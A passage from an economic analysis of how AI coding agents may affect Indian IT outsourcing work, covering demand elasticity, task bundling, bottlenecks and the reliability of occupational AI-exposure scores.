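The app results don't transfer easily to outsourcing, because the study did not cover the custom business software that vendors sell. A new app may go unused, but a bank that pays for a billing change has a use for it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more relevant evidence, from engineers at about 700 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, engineers submitted 23% more code changes for review. The number of tasks they completed and put into service did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

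These bottlenecks weaken both sides of the argument. If coding is twice as fast but reviews are slower, the labour needed to finish a product falls by much less than half, so fewer jobs are at risk. The price also falls by less, so clients have less reason to order more software.

Lower prices could also lead clients to order some projects that were not worthwhile before. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) gives the examples of software for one person, one situation or a temporary need. A branch manager who wants a dashboard for a three-month campaign could not justify six to eight weeks of a vendor's time, but might pay for two days. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Luke Melas-Kyriazi reports that a study of 500 companies using the coding tool Cursor found that better models increased demand for AI. The company that sells Cursor took part in the study, and more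 demand for AI does not necessarily mean more demand for programmers.

The branch manager might also use a tool like the one Mukund Jha sells to make the dashboard without a vendor. Demand for software could then be highly elastic, but vendors' employees might still get little of the new work. Vendors would benefit most from projects that are newly affordable but still too difficult or risky for clients to do themselves, such as replacing an old accounts system.

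### New tasks around the agents

AI can also create new tasks. Acemoglu and another economist, Pascual Restrepo, developed the standard theory of how this affects employment. In their theory, automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also lowers costs, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines also increase demand for labour, which they call the reinstatement effect. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but that displacement was stronger over the next three decades. New tasks can therefore make up for lost ones, but they may not arrive fast enough.

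Coding agents have already created some new tasks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the time to write an agent's specification for a medium-sized feature at 45 to 90 minutes, and the time for a senior developer to check each suggestion at 4.3 minutes. The economist Servaas Storm expects AI to create jobs in monitoring and correcting its output, because it produces errors, security risks and brittle code. Some of this work is extra, but some replaces the instructions and checks that human programmers also needed.

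The larger opportunity for Indian vendors is making AI work inside big companies, which often have old software and disorganised data. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, calls the difference between what AI can do and what companies use it for a "deployment gap", according to Rest of World. He told investors about old systems that only contractors in their seventies still understand. Before a bank can let an agent answer questions about its accounts, someone has to clean the records, connect the agent to the systems that hold them and decide what it may change. In late 2025, the bank UBS said such preparation would probably take companies two to three years and that under 15% of organisations were using generative AI in a meaningful way, Slashdot reported.

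Vendors already earn money from this work. TCS reported AI services revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 7.5% of its total, up from $1.8 billion a quarter earlier. The increase was about 1.6% of its annual revenue, enough to offset an equal decline in its other work. AI services made up 5.5% of Infosys's revenue in the last quarter of 2025. However, some of this AI revenue may come from ordinary work under a new name, and a vendor whose agents replace a client's offshore team loses the fees for that team.

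Some in the industry compare this work with the Y2K repairs, which made Indian vendors rich, and hope for a series of smaller booms as the technology changes. Like those repairs, cleaning up a company's data is mostly a one-off job, but supervising its AI agents could provide work for as long as they run.

### Forecasts that volume will outweigh price cuts

In August 2026, the brokerage CLSA forecast that "AI volumes could supersede deflation by FY30", the year ending in March 2030, according to Webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). Deflation here is the revenue that vendors lose as they pass productivity gains on to clients. CLSA expects the industry's dollar revenue to be growing at a mid- to high-single-digit rate by fiscal 2031. It also warns that hardware and software companies could take a larger share of AI spending, and that the near-term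 effect on vendors will be negative. In late 2025, Infosys described AI-led volume as a bigger force than deflation, reversing its 2024 view.

These are the opinions of a broker and a vendor, not evidence that demand will respond as they expect. They are also about revenue, which can grow while employment falls. In the example with a 30% labour saving and a 27.5% price cut, an elasticity of 1.05 would raise revenue by 1.6% but reduce employment by 1.9%. CLSA itself noted that revenue per employee had improved. In Webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026), another brokerage, Systematix, expects demand for AI projects to keep vendors relevant without relieving "the pressure on labour-based models".

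### Would the same people get the work?

The main weakness in the case for more work is that the new jobs may go to people other than those who lose theirs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* predicts that displacement will fall mainly on junior developers and offshore teams, while the extra checking will fall on senior developers. Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the developers who benefit from AI tools tend to be senior and from richer countries.

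The earlier team had one senior engineer at $60 an hour, two mid-level engineers at $30 and seven juniors at $15. If agents cut the junior hours in each project by 60% and extra checking raises the senior hours by 50%, total hours per project fall by 37%. Labour costs fall by only 15%, because the hours saved are the cheapest ones. If the price also falls by 15%, the elasticity of demand has to be about 2.9 for the vendor to keep ten people. Even then, it would need only four or five juniors instead of seven.

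New AI work also differs from the small tickets that vendors are used to sending offshore. Systematix sees an opportunity in forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with a client to adapt AI to its business. These engineers need the tacit knowledge that a good specification was supposed to make unnecessary. Ashwin Venkatesan of the advisory firm HFS Research told Rest of World that Indian vendors have a "consulting muscle gap" compared with Accenture, Deloitte or McKinsey, and usually get involved after a consulting firm has defined the problem.

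Defenders of the optimistic view answer that workers can retrain. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues model the American labour market as AI improves over 20 years. Even when they make AI 90% cheaper to adopt, or increase workers' exposure to it ninefold, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%, largely because workers retrain. India's five largest vendors had trained more than 250,000 employees on AI by mid-2025, according to Rest of World. A short course on AI tools may be enough for a junior tester to prepare data or check an agent's output, but it does not qualify them to redesign a bank's lending process.

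Vendors can also change their mix of staff without dismissing many people. With attrition of 13% a year, a vendor that stopped hiring would shrink by 30% in about two and a half years. This protects current employees, but graduates who would otherwise have been hired miss out on those jobs.

Whether automation helps a worker depends largely on how many different tasks the job contains. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas models a worker who divides the day among several tasks, where the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task. If a machine takes over two of four equal tasks, the worker has twice as much time for the other two and can do each twice as well. Output then rises as long as the machine does its tasks more than half as well as the worker did. A developer who also talks to clients and reviews designs might therefore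 keep the job at higher pay if demand is elastic. A worker who only follows an L1 support script has little else to do once an agent can follow it, and companies have more reason to automate that job because they save the whole salary.

Employment in an industry can also grow in one country while it disappears in another. Americans consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth at the end of the 19th century as at the beginning, and American mills hired more workers even as each worker's output rose nearly thirtyfold. The new mill jobs did not help the hand spinners in India who had lost their work to machines.

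## The case that specified coding is only part of what clients buy

Clients pay a large software vendor not only to write code but also to understand their old systems, coordinate changes to them and take responsibility when they fail. A language model might therefore automate a task without replacing the service around it. India's hand spinners were in a different position, because machines could make all the yarn they sold.

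Nirmit Biswas, an analyst at the firm Market Research Future, told Rest of World that large companies outsource "complex, interdependent systems with accountability attached" rather than isolated tasks. If he is right, an agent could write the code for the bank's rebate, but the bank would still pay a vendor to fit it into the billing system and keep that system running. Biswas expects AI to affect about a fifth of the effort in traditional IT delivery, but says this does not put a similar share of revenue at risk. Ishan Talathi, a co-founder of the Indian cloud company CloudPe, told the same reporter that up to half of traditional outsourcing work is exposed, including routine coding and testing. The article gives no calculation for either figure.

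### How much faster coding shortens a project

A simple formula shows why the share of coding matters. If coding is a share s of the total effort and becomes k times faster, then:

Remaining effort = (1 − s) + s/k

If an agent makes coding five times faster, a project that is 30% coding takes 24% less effort, while a ticket that is 80% coding takes 64% less. Even if coding took no time, the saving could not exceed coding's original share of the effort.

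| Share of effort that is coding | Saving if coding is 2 times faster | 5 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 64% | 80% |

This supports the claim that small, specified tasks are the most exposed to automation. Other people do the analysis before a ticket reaches the developer and the final checks afterwards, so the developer's work is mostly coding. But the analysis and checks are also part of the project, so a large percentage saving on each ticket is a much smaller percentage saving on the whole project.

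The percentage of hours a vendor saves can fall between the percentage saved on coding and the percentage saved on the whole project. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours. The bank's staff spend 400 of them on specifications and checks, and the vendor spends 600, half of them on coding. Coding five times faster saves 240 hours, which is 80% of the coding time, 40% of the hours the vendor can bill and 24% of the project. In the German projects, the bank's staff did much of the work around the code, so this work would have done little to protect the vendors' billable hours.

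Estimates of how much of their time developers spend coding vary widely. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in mid-2024. The developers reported spending about 11% of their week on coding, 12% on communication and meetings, 9% on debugging, 6% on design and 5% on code review. Only 8% of those invited gave complete answers, and a security drive at Microsoft at the time may have changed their usual week. A team that receives fully specified tickets probably spends more of its time coding than these developers did.

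The definition of coding matters even more. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on giving coding agents a company's internal knowledge, reviews several studies of how developers spend their time. In one, coding and related work, such as debugging and tidying up existing code, took more than 60% of their time. In another, 78 professionals observed for 3,148 hours spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. Coding agents also read and debug code, so the narrow figure of 11% probably understates how much of a developer's work they could speed up.

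### Old systems and private code

Vendors often say that their knowledge of clients' systems protects them. N. Chandrasekaran, the chairperson of the group that owns TCS, told a conference in February 2026 that the industry's real value lies in understanding each client's business and technology, according to Rest of World. Nandan Nilekani told Infosys's shareholders that the complexity of large companies and the need to upgrade old systems would sustain demand, according to Free Press Journal's *Nandan Nilekani Says AI Will Amplify Infosys, Not Replace IT Services Model*. Both have a commercial interest in the argument, but old systems can be hard to understand. The German bank's current-account system, for example, contained rules that its own business department had forgotten.

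This knowledge protects only those who have it, so high staff turnover weakens the vendors' argument unless they keep a stable core of experienced people on each account. Knowing how a system works may also bring less influence than vendors hope. Ashwin Venkatesan of HFS Research told Rest of World that "familiarity alone is not enough", because working closely with a client's systems doesn't mean being involved in its important decisions.

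HSBC's *Unpacking the 'SaaS-pocalypse' and the 'AI Fear Trade'* (2026), written for the bank's private clients, argues that general models trained mostly on public data are unlikely to replace the big software companies, because the code of large business systems is proprietary and closely guarded, so AI companies cannot train their models on it. In the HSBC podcast *Can AI replace software?*, Stephen Bersey, the bank's head of US technology research, accepts that AI could replace some narrow legal or image-editing programs, because models can learn from public legal documents and billions of public images, but software that runs a bank has no comparable public record.

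HSBC is defending companies that sell software products, and its argument is weaker for vendors that write and maintain code for clients. A start-up trying to copy a rival's accounting system can't see the rival's code, but a bank can give an agent access to its own. The agent doesn't need to have been trained on that code, just as a new developer in Bengaluru doesn't need to have studied it at university. The agent may still be less reliable on unfamiliar code, and trials on large code bases can measure by how much.

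Bersey also argues that language models make unpredictable errors, and that no errors are acceptable in a Swiss bank's general ledger. This is a good reason not to let a language model keep the ledger, but a weaker reason not to let one write the ledger's software, because the finished program follows fixed rules whoever wrote it. People can test the program before the bank uses it, although tests may miss some faults, as they do with human programmers' work.

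Finally, HSBC argues that customers do not always choose the cheapest product. Free alternatives to Microsoft Office have existed for many years, but Bersey says few large companies have adopted them. Outsourcing clients may be more sensitive to price, since many sent work to India to save money.

### Responsibility, coordination and access

If the rebate program overcharges customers, the bank has to answer to them and perhaps to a regulator. It can require its vendor to fix the fault and, if the contract allows, to pay for the damage, but it cannot sue an AI agent. In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano asks who is legally responsible when a human signs something an AI drafted and it goes wrong. He writes that banks and regulators "need someone to blame".

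Outcome-based pricing makes this responsibility part of what the client pays for. Suppose a vendor agrees to run the billing system and cover the cost of any serious failure. If such a failure has a 5% chance each year and would cost $2 million, the promise costs the vendor $100,000 a year on average. The vendor can charge for that even if its staff work few hours.

But accountability protects contracts more than jobs. The bank wants a company with enough money and a reputation to lose, which does not require a large team. If agents let the vendor run the system with 60 people instead of 100, the vendor could still make the same promise. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts, so they may also claim much of the saving.

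Coordination is harder to reduce to a specification. The rebate may affect the invoices, the general ledger and the customers' website, and a different team may maintain each. Someone has to decide which change goes first and whose work can wait. Garicano compares this with a building contract that sets a completion date but does not specify what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. A manager settles such matters through the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which economists call residual decision rights.

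Disagreements between AI agents can stop work. In Zerodha's *How Indian IT can flip the AI script, ft. Ameya P*, an interviewee describes a company whose system froze when three of its agents disagreed with the others, because the system had no way to resolve the dispute. The company could presumably add a rule for settling disagreements, but a person would still have to choose the rule and answer for the result.

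Clients also need to control who can see sensitive data and change live systems. A vendor whose staff have passed a bank's security checks has an advantage over a newcomer, and an agent would need permission too. But this need for control could also favor agents, because the bank might worry less about an agent on its own computers than about dozens of people in another country.

Using AI also creates new responsibilities. Everest Group analyst Iti Choudary said in Moneycontrol's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* that vendors will need to design systems that can switch to another model. Otherwise, a client that relies on a single model could lose an important service if the AI company withdraws that model.

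### When automation removes a job and when it raises the value of the rest

Economists call a task a weak link if a shortage of it holds back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a combination of tasks. For two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, a simple version of their equation is:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so every task is essential. With σ = 0.5, the equation becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If coding (Y₁) and everything else (Y₂) both equal 10, total output (Y) is 5. Five times as much coding raises it to 8.3, a 67% increase, and unlimited coding can raise it only to 10. The share-of-effort formula gives the same 67% increase in output per hour for a project that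 is half coding.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on a desktop computer as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. These arguments are about whole economies, and nobody has measured σ for an outsourcing contract. The logic still applies if a client cannot use more code until someone has decided what it should do and connected it to other systems.

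Weak links can make the remaining work more valuable, as in the model Imas describes. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason. But someone other than the programmer who used to do the automated task may do the remaining ones.

The effect of automating one task in a job depends on how hard that task is to separate from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the tasks are easy to separate, the bundle is weak. AI takes over one task and the job becomes narrower, which reduces the demand for labour if customers do not buy much more of the product. In a strong bundle, the tasks are hard to separate, so AI helps the worker with one task but the worker still provides the whole service.

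In accounting, a bookkeeping clerk mainly records transactions and reconciles accounts, tasks that are easy to separate from other work. An accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and bears the legal risk. Silicon Continent reports official US projections that employment of accountants and auditors will grow by 5% through 2034, while employment of bookkeeping and similar clerks will fall by 6% over the decade.

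Garicano lists three things that make a bundle stronger, all of which can occur in outsourced work:

- Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A routine support call may uncover a much more difficult problem.
- Doing one task makes a worker better at another, as when fixing a fault teaches a developer how an old system behaves.
- It is hard to tell whose contribution caused a success or a failure.

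A Chinese customer service company that had used its own specialised AI model for two years still needed human agents to notice what customers were not saying openly. A senior manager said separating the delicate parts of a call from the routine ones would require constant switching between AI and people. Even L1 support, which looks like the easiest work to automate because it follows a script, may therefore keep some human staff.

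Coding is much less tied to other work when it comes as a specified ticket, because the specification and the acceptance test already separate it from the rest of the project. The same would be true of tickets written for an in-house team.

Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, which models how companies decide whether to divide work. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but dividing the work forces each new person to reconstruct what the last one did. A machine with standard interfaces makes division easier. Where the tasks stay together, the most expert job can survive while the less expert role below it disappears. At the bank, an analyst who understands the rebate might direct an agent and keep the job, while the developer who used to receive the ticket loses the work.

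Workers also differ in how well they can do the tasks that remain after automation. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) estimates that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average, but that the effect on each person's wages depends on their full range of skills.

Job advertisements provide some evidence for the same conclusion. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reviews work by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who distinguished automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it. In hundreds of millions of postings from 39 countries, they found that only automation that lowers the required expertise predicted wage stagnation and job losses. They warn that a comparison of 39 countries has limited statistical power.

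### What agents can do besides coding

The main objection to this case is that agents now also draft specifications, write tests and produce documentation, so the share of a project protected from automation is shrinking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and 80% and then 82% reported spending less time writing code. The results suggest that AI may also reduce the preparatory work around coding. The interviewee in Zerodha's article says that project planning now produces a text file that goes directly into a coding tool.

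Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* why automation may spread from coding to the steps next to it. If a person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps, adding another step does not require another check. AI may therefore take over a step even if that step, taken by itself, would be cheaper for a person to do.

In the earlier ticket example, an agent with a 90% success rate, a $5 running cost and a $60 check produces accepted code for $72 on average. If a person writes the tests for $50, the total is $122. The agent would need $72 to produce accepted tests separately, so the person is cheaper. But if the agent does both steps and someone checks them together, each attempt costs $70 and succeeds 81% of the time, which brings the total down to $86. If the agent's success rate were below 70% per step, it would be cheaper for the person to write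 the tests. A modest improvement in the model could therefore lead firms to automate several steps at once.

The saving assumes that the combined check costs no more than the original one. If it cost more than $89, the bank would do better to have the person write the tests. The calculation also leaves out the value of independent tests. An agent that misunderstands the rebate may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

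Demirer and colleagues tested the theory with data on tasks in American occupations and on people's use of Anthropic's Claude models. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than by chance, and among similar steps, those with neighbours done by AI were more likely to be done by AI too. A language model had put the occupational tasks in order, which could have introduced errors, but the clusters also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order.

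The next table shows what this could mean for a hypothetical 100-hour project. Coding, testing and documentation become five times faster, and drafting the specification becomes twice as fast.

| Part of the project | Hours before | If agents only write code | If agents also draft and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Tests and documentation | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Drafting the specification | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
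| Finding out what the client wants | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coordination and final checks | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Looking after the running system | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 52.5 |

The saving roughly doubles, from 24% to 47.5%, though five extra hours of final checks would cut it to 42.5%. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced their code review time, although some said it helped them write tests faster.

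Agents can also recover some knowledge of old systems. An agent could find and describe the rules that the German bank's business department had forgotten, because they were still in the code. It could not learn from the code alone whether the bank still wanted a particular rule. People would have to tell it, though only once if they wrote the answer down.

Better models will not by themselves settle who has authority over a project or who pays for a failure. Garicano thinks AI could in principle acquire the legal and social standing to take on these responsibilities, but points out that the institutions that give people this standing, such as professional licensing and courts, took centuries to build. Even an agent that can write a perfect specification needs the billing department to explain what the department wants. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary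 of a talk he gave in July 2026, adds that people may refuse to share what they know with someone they do not trust.

But vendors may not keep this work. A bank could have its own analysts direct the agents and accept the risk of failure itself. In November 2026, the brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities warned that greater use of AI agents by global banks could put further pressure on Indian vendors' traditional revenue (Webindia123, *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure*, 2026). Kotak also expects rising investment in AI to create strong opportunities for mid-sized vendors.

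## Which tasks score as most exposed, and how sound the scores are

Researchers have estimated how exposed nearly every American occupation is to language models, and people often rely on these scores to predict which work the models will automate first. Programming is among the most exposed work, but much other desk work also scores highly. The scores do not show whether small, specified coding tasks are more exposed than the rest of software work, and they depend heavily on the method used.

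### From a task to a score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the most widely used scores. They took their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. Raters put each task into one of three classes:

- no exposure, if a language model saves little time or lowers the quality of the result;
- direct exposure, if a model alone can at least halve the time at equal quality;
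- software-dependent exposure, if a model alone cannot halve the time but additional software built on it could.

Equal quality means whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rebate ticket is directly exposed if a developer with a chatbot can finish it in half the time, even if the bank still needs the developer for the other half. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Saving 45% of the time on a task does not count as exposure, while savings of 50% and 95% count the same.

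They combine the classes into three measures for each occupation. If D is the share of tasks with direct exposure and S the share with software-dependent exposure, then:

α = D

β = D + 0.5 × S

ζ = D + S

If a job has ten tasks, of which five are directly exposed, four depend on software and one is unexposed, then α is 0.5, β is 0.7 and ζ is 0.9. Later studies mostly use β, which gives software-dependent tasks half credit because someone would have to pay for the software.

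People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, both rated the tasks. They agreed on whether exposure was direct for 81% of tasks, not much more than the 75% or so expected by chance, given that each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed. Agreement was much better for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing programmers with bookkeepers than to comparing one programming task with another.

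### Abilities, responsibility and actual use

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) scored occupations by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. They linked progress in AI to the human abilities listed in O\*NET and gave high scores to occupations that depend on abilities where AI is strong. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, use a similar method for part of their score. They rate AI at 0.95 for written comprehension, 0.85 for putting information in order and 0.30 for near vision. A job that relied equally on those three abilities would score 0.70. Such a score cannot distinguish a well-specified ticket from a vague one if both need the same abilities.

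Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) adjusted the ability-based score for how far AI is likely to complement the worker, reducing it for jobs in which people will probably stay in charge, for example because mistakes have serious consequences. A judge and a clerk may both spend the day reading and writing, but the adjustment lowers the judge's score by more. The adjusted score comes closer to measuring the risk of displacement, but it depends on a judgement about which decisions society will leave to machines.

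In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which combines the β scores with records of what people do with its Claude models at work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes the calculation. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed and it appears at least 100 times in the usage data. It gets full weight if people hand the whole task to the model and half weight if they work on it with the model. Anthropic then averages the results, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

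Suppose people in the ten-task job use Claude for only three of the nine exposed tasks, automating one and sharing the other two with it. If all ten tasks take equally long, observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 20%, compared with a β of 70%.

### Software tasks beside other office tasks

The table ranks several software and office occupations by observed exposure. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the exact figures for the top three. In the list published by CBS News, sales representatives are sixth at 63%. The last four occupations in the table rank below them, so each scores at most 63%. The final column shows Anthropic's figure for how much of the work in the wider occupational group a model could theoretically speed up.

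| Occupation | Wider group | Observed exposure | Theoretical exposure of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | Computer and mathematical | 74.5% | 94% |
| Customer service representatives, including call-centre agents | Office and administrative | 70.1% | 90% |
| Data entry keyers | Office and administrative | 67.1% | 90% |
| Software developers | Computer and mathematical | 63% at most | 94% |
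| Software testers | Computer and mathematical | 63% at most | 94% |
| Computer support staff | Computer and mathematical | 63% at most | 94% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Office and administrative | 63% at most | 90% |

Programmers rank first, but only four points above customer service staff and seven above data entry keyers, so the ranking gives little reason to single out coding. Companies often outsource all of these jobs, so the top of the ranking fits the view that outsourced work is highly exposed.

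Programmers score at least 11 points higher than software developers. In American statistics, programmers are mainly people who write and test code, often to someone else's design, while developers' tasks include analysing what users need and judging whether a design is feasible. Programmers may score higher because their work is closer to completing a specified ticket than to deciding what to build. But the gap could also reflect who uses Claude, which is especially popular for coding. Both occupations include in-house staff as well as outsourced workers.

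The two groups have nearly the same theoretical exposure, but actual use varies widely within them. Claude covers 33% of computer and mathematical work as a whole, less than half the figure for programmers. Anthropic suggests that legal limits, special software and the need for human checks may explain why use falls short of what is possible.

Eloundou and colleagues also compared the 2023 human ratings with the skills each occupation needs. With other skills held constant, β was 0.62 higher in the occupation where programming matters most than in the one where it matters least, and the equivalent difference for writing was 0.47. Occupations that rely more on science and critical thinking scored lower. Several of the occupations that GPT-4 rated highest do fairly well-defined office work, including proofreaders (95.5%) and correspondence clerks (95.2%).

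Exposure scores for clerical jobs may overstate how much clerical workers use AI now. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared exposure scores with a survey of workers and found that clerical and administrative staff used AI less than their scores predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that many of these workers have modest technical skills or face rules about compliance and private data. Workers with a lot of autonomy tended to use AI more than predicted. An offshore clerk who follows a client's procedures has little autonomy, so the clerk's use of AI is probably a poor guide to whether the client could automate the work.

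Measures of use also have problems. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four. Anthropic's measure also inherits errors from the older scores, because it gives zero to any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as unexposed, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that combined scores of this kind therefore cannot be independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

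Observed exposure matches official employment forecasts slightly better than β does, which is a modest point in its favour. For every ten-point increase in observed exposure, the US government's projection of an occupation's employment growth to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. Anthropic found no such relationship for β alone. But the government projections are forecasts too, so the match does not show that exposed jobs will disappear.

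### When another model does the rating

GPT-4 produced one of the two original sets of ratings, and many later studies rely on it. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks and instructions to test how much the choice of model matters. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%.

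Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the average job had 14% of its tasks exposed according to one model and 51% according to another. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, but Google's Gemini ranked them much lower. Accountants' work overlaps with bookkeeping, so small gaps between the scores for bookkeepers and programmers are weak evidence of a real difference in exposure.

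According to *AI Exposure Scores*, the models differed most on supervisory jobs and on jobs that mix mental and physical work, and were more consistent on purely physical or purely linguistic work. Coding to a specification is closer to linguistic work, so the finding that programmers are highly exposed may be more reliable than their exact score. The exposure of a team leader who divides up the tickets is harder to judge.

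A single model can also give the same task different labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the labels of more than 20% of tasks. They argue that a model asked for a score without evidence relies on its priors, the general associations between jobs and AI that it learned in training.

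As an alternative, the researchers gave three models recent news reports and research abstracts about each task, along with facts about the workplace. Disagreement between temperature settings then fell below 1.6%. Five judges, all researchers on the study or members of their group, compared 200 cases in which the two methods gave different labels. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases, though the judges agreed with one another only moderately. The evidence-based scores also matched observed Claude use somewhat better. Stable scores can still be wrong, especially if news reports exaggerate what AI can do.

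A related problem is that most scores come without an explanation. Usually, a rater sees a list of things AI can do and gives a task a label. To address this, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had a language model play a worker, split the task into steps, estimate the time for each and work out how much time a chatbot would save. They ran every simulation three times and used the median result.

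The usual method estimated that AI could save 80 to 100% of the time spent taking restaurant reservations. The new method, in which language models simulate workers doing the task step by step, put the saving at 0 to 25%, because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's systems could not update the waiting list. Across 857 occupations, the usual method estimated that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 68.7% of occupations, compared with 46.6% under the new method. The new estimates may also be wrong, since the simulated workers are still language models, but a reader can see which step caused an error.

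Wan and colleagues found that, apart from limits inherent in chatbots, such as their inability to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. Both matter a great deal for a vendor working on a bank's accounts, but the study covered chatbots, not agents with access to a client's systems.

### How much should unfinished software count?

The half credit for software-dependent tasks affects the scores more than almost anything else. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues scored 18,796 combinations of occupation and task with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They ran the models with and without background evidence, and with and without adjusting the results to match observed Claude use. The number of Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5 ranged from 30.1 million with both the evidence and the adjustment to 69.0 million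 with neither.

The score is called α when software-dependent tasks get no credit, β when they get half credit, and ζ when they get full credit. The next table shows how many millions of Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5. Both sets of 2026 scores use background evidence.

| Credit for software-dependent tasks | 2023 scores | 2026 scores | 2026 scores adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
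| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 scores, the number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, although every row assumes the same AI. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that data cannot settle which credit is right, because the choice depends on how much future software should count today. The newer scores vary less from row to row because most of the newer models put more tasks in the direct class and all of them put fewer in the software-dependent class.

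This choice affects outsourced coding. Mouchel and colleagues told their models that coding is a typical case of direct exposure, but that work needing access to a company's internal systems is software-dependent. The rebate ticket fits both descriptions, so it would score 1 if a rater thought mainly of writing the code and 0.5 if the rater thought mainly of connecting an agent to the bank's billing system. For a bank that has already connected an agent, 1 is the better score.

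The same study also tested whether the 2023 scores could predict which tasks people use Claude for. Among tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed, the scores did little better than chance. When one used task and one unused task were drawn at random, the used one had the higher 2023 score 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 64 to 67% for the newer scores. The 2023 scores separate desk work from cooking or plumbing well, but they are little help in predicting which desk tasks people will use Claude for first.

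Sudhanshu Rai also argues that both the Eloundou and Felten scores largely relabel the mental content of jobs instead of measuring something specific to AI. Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relationship between their scores and those of Felten and colleagues after controlling for other measures, including how routine and how manual each job is. This is compatible with Rai's argument, because both scores can reflect features common to all desk work and still have little else in common.

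The change from older automation scores fits this explanation. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, reports that measures designed for earlier computers gave high scores to repetitive jobs, while recent measures give high scores to "brain work". If the recent scores mostly measure brain work, they will rank programmers highly whether the programmers follow a detailed specification or design a system from scratch.

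### Why COBOL scores below soldering

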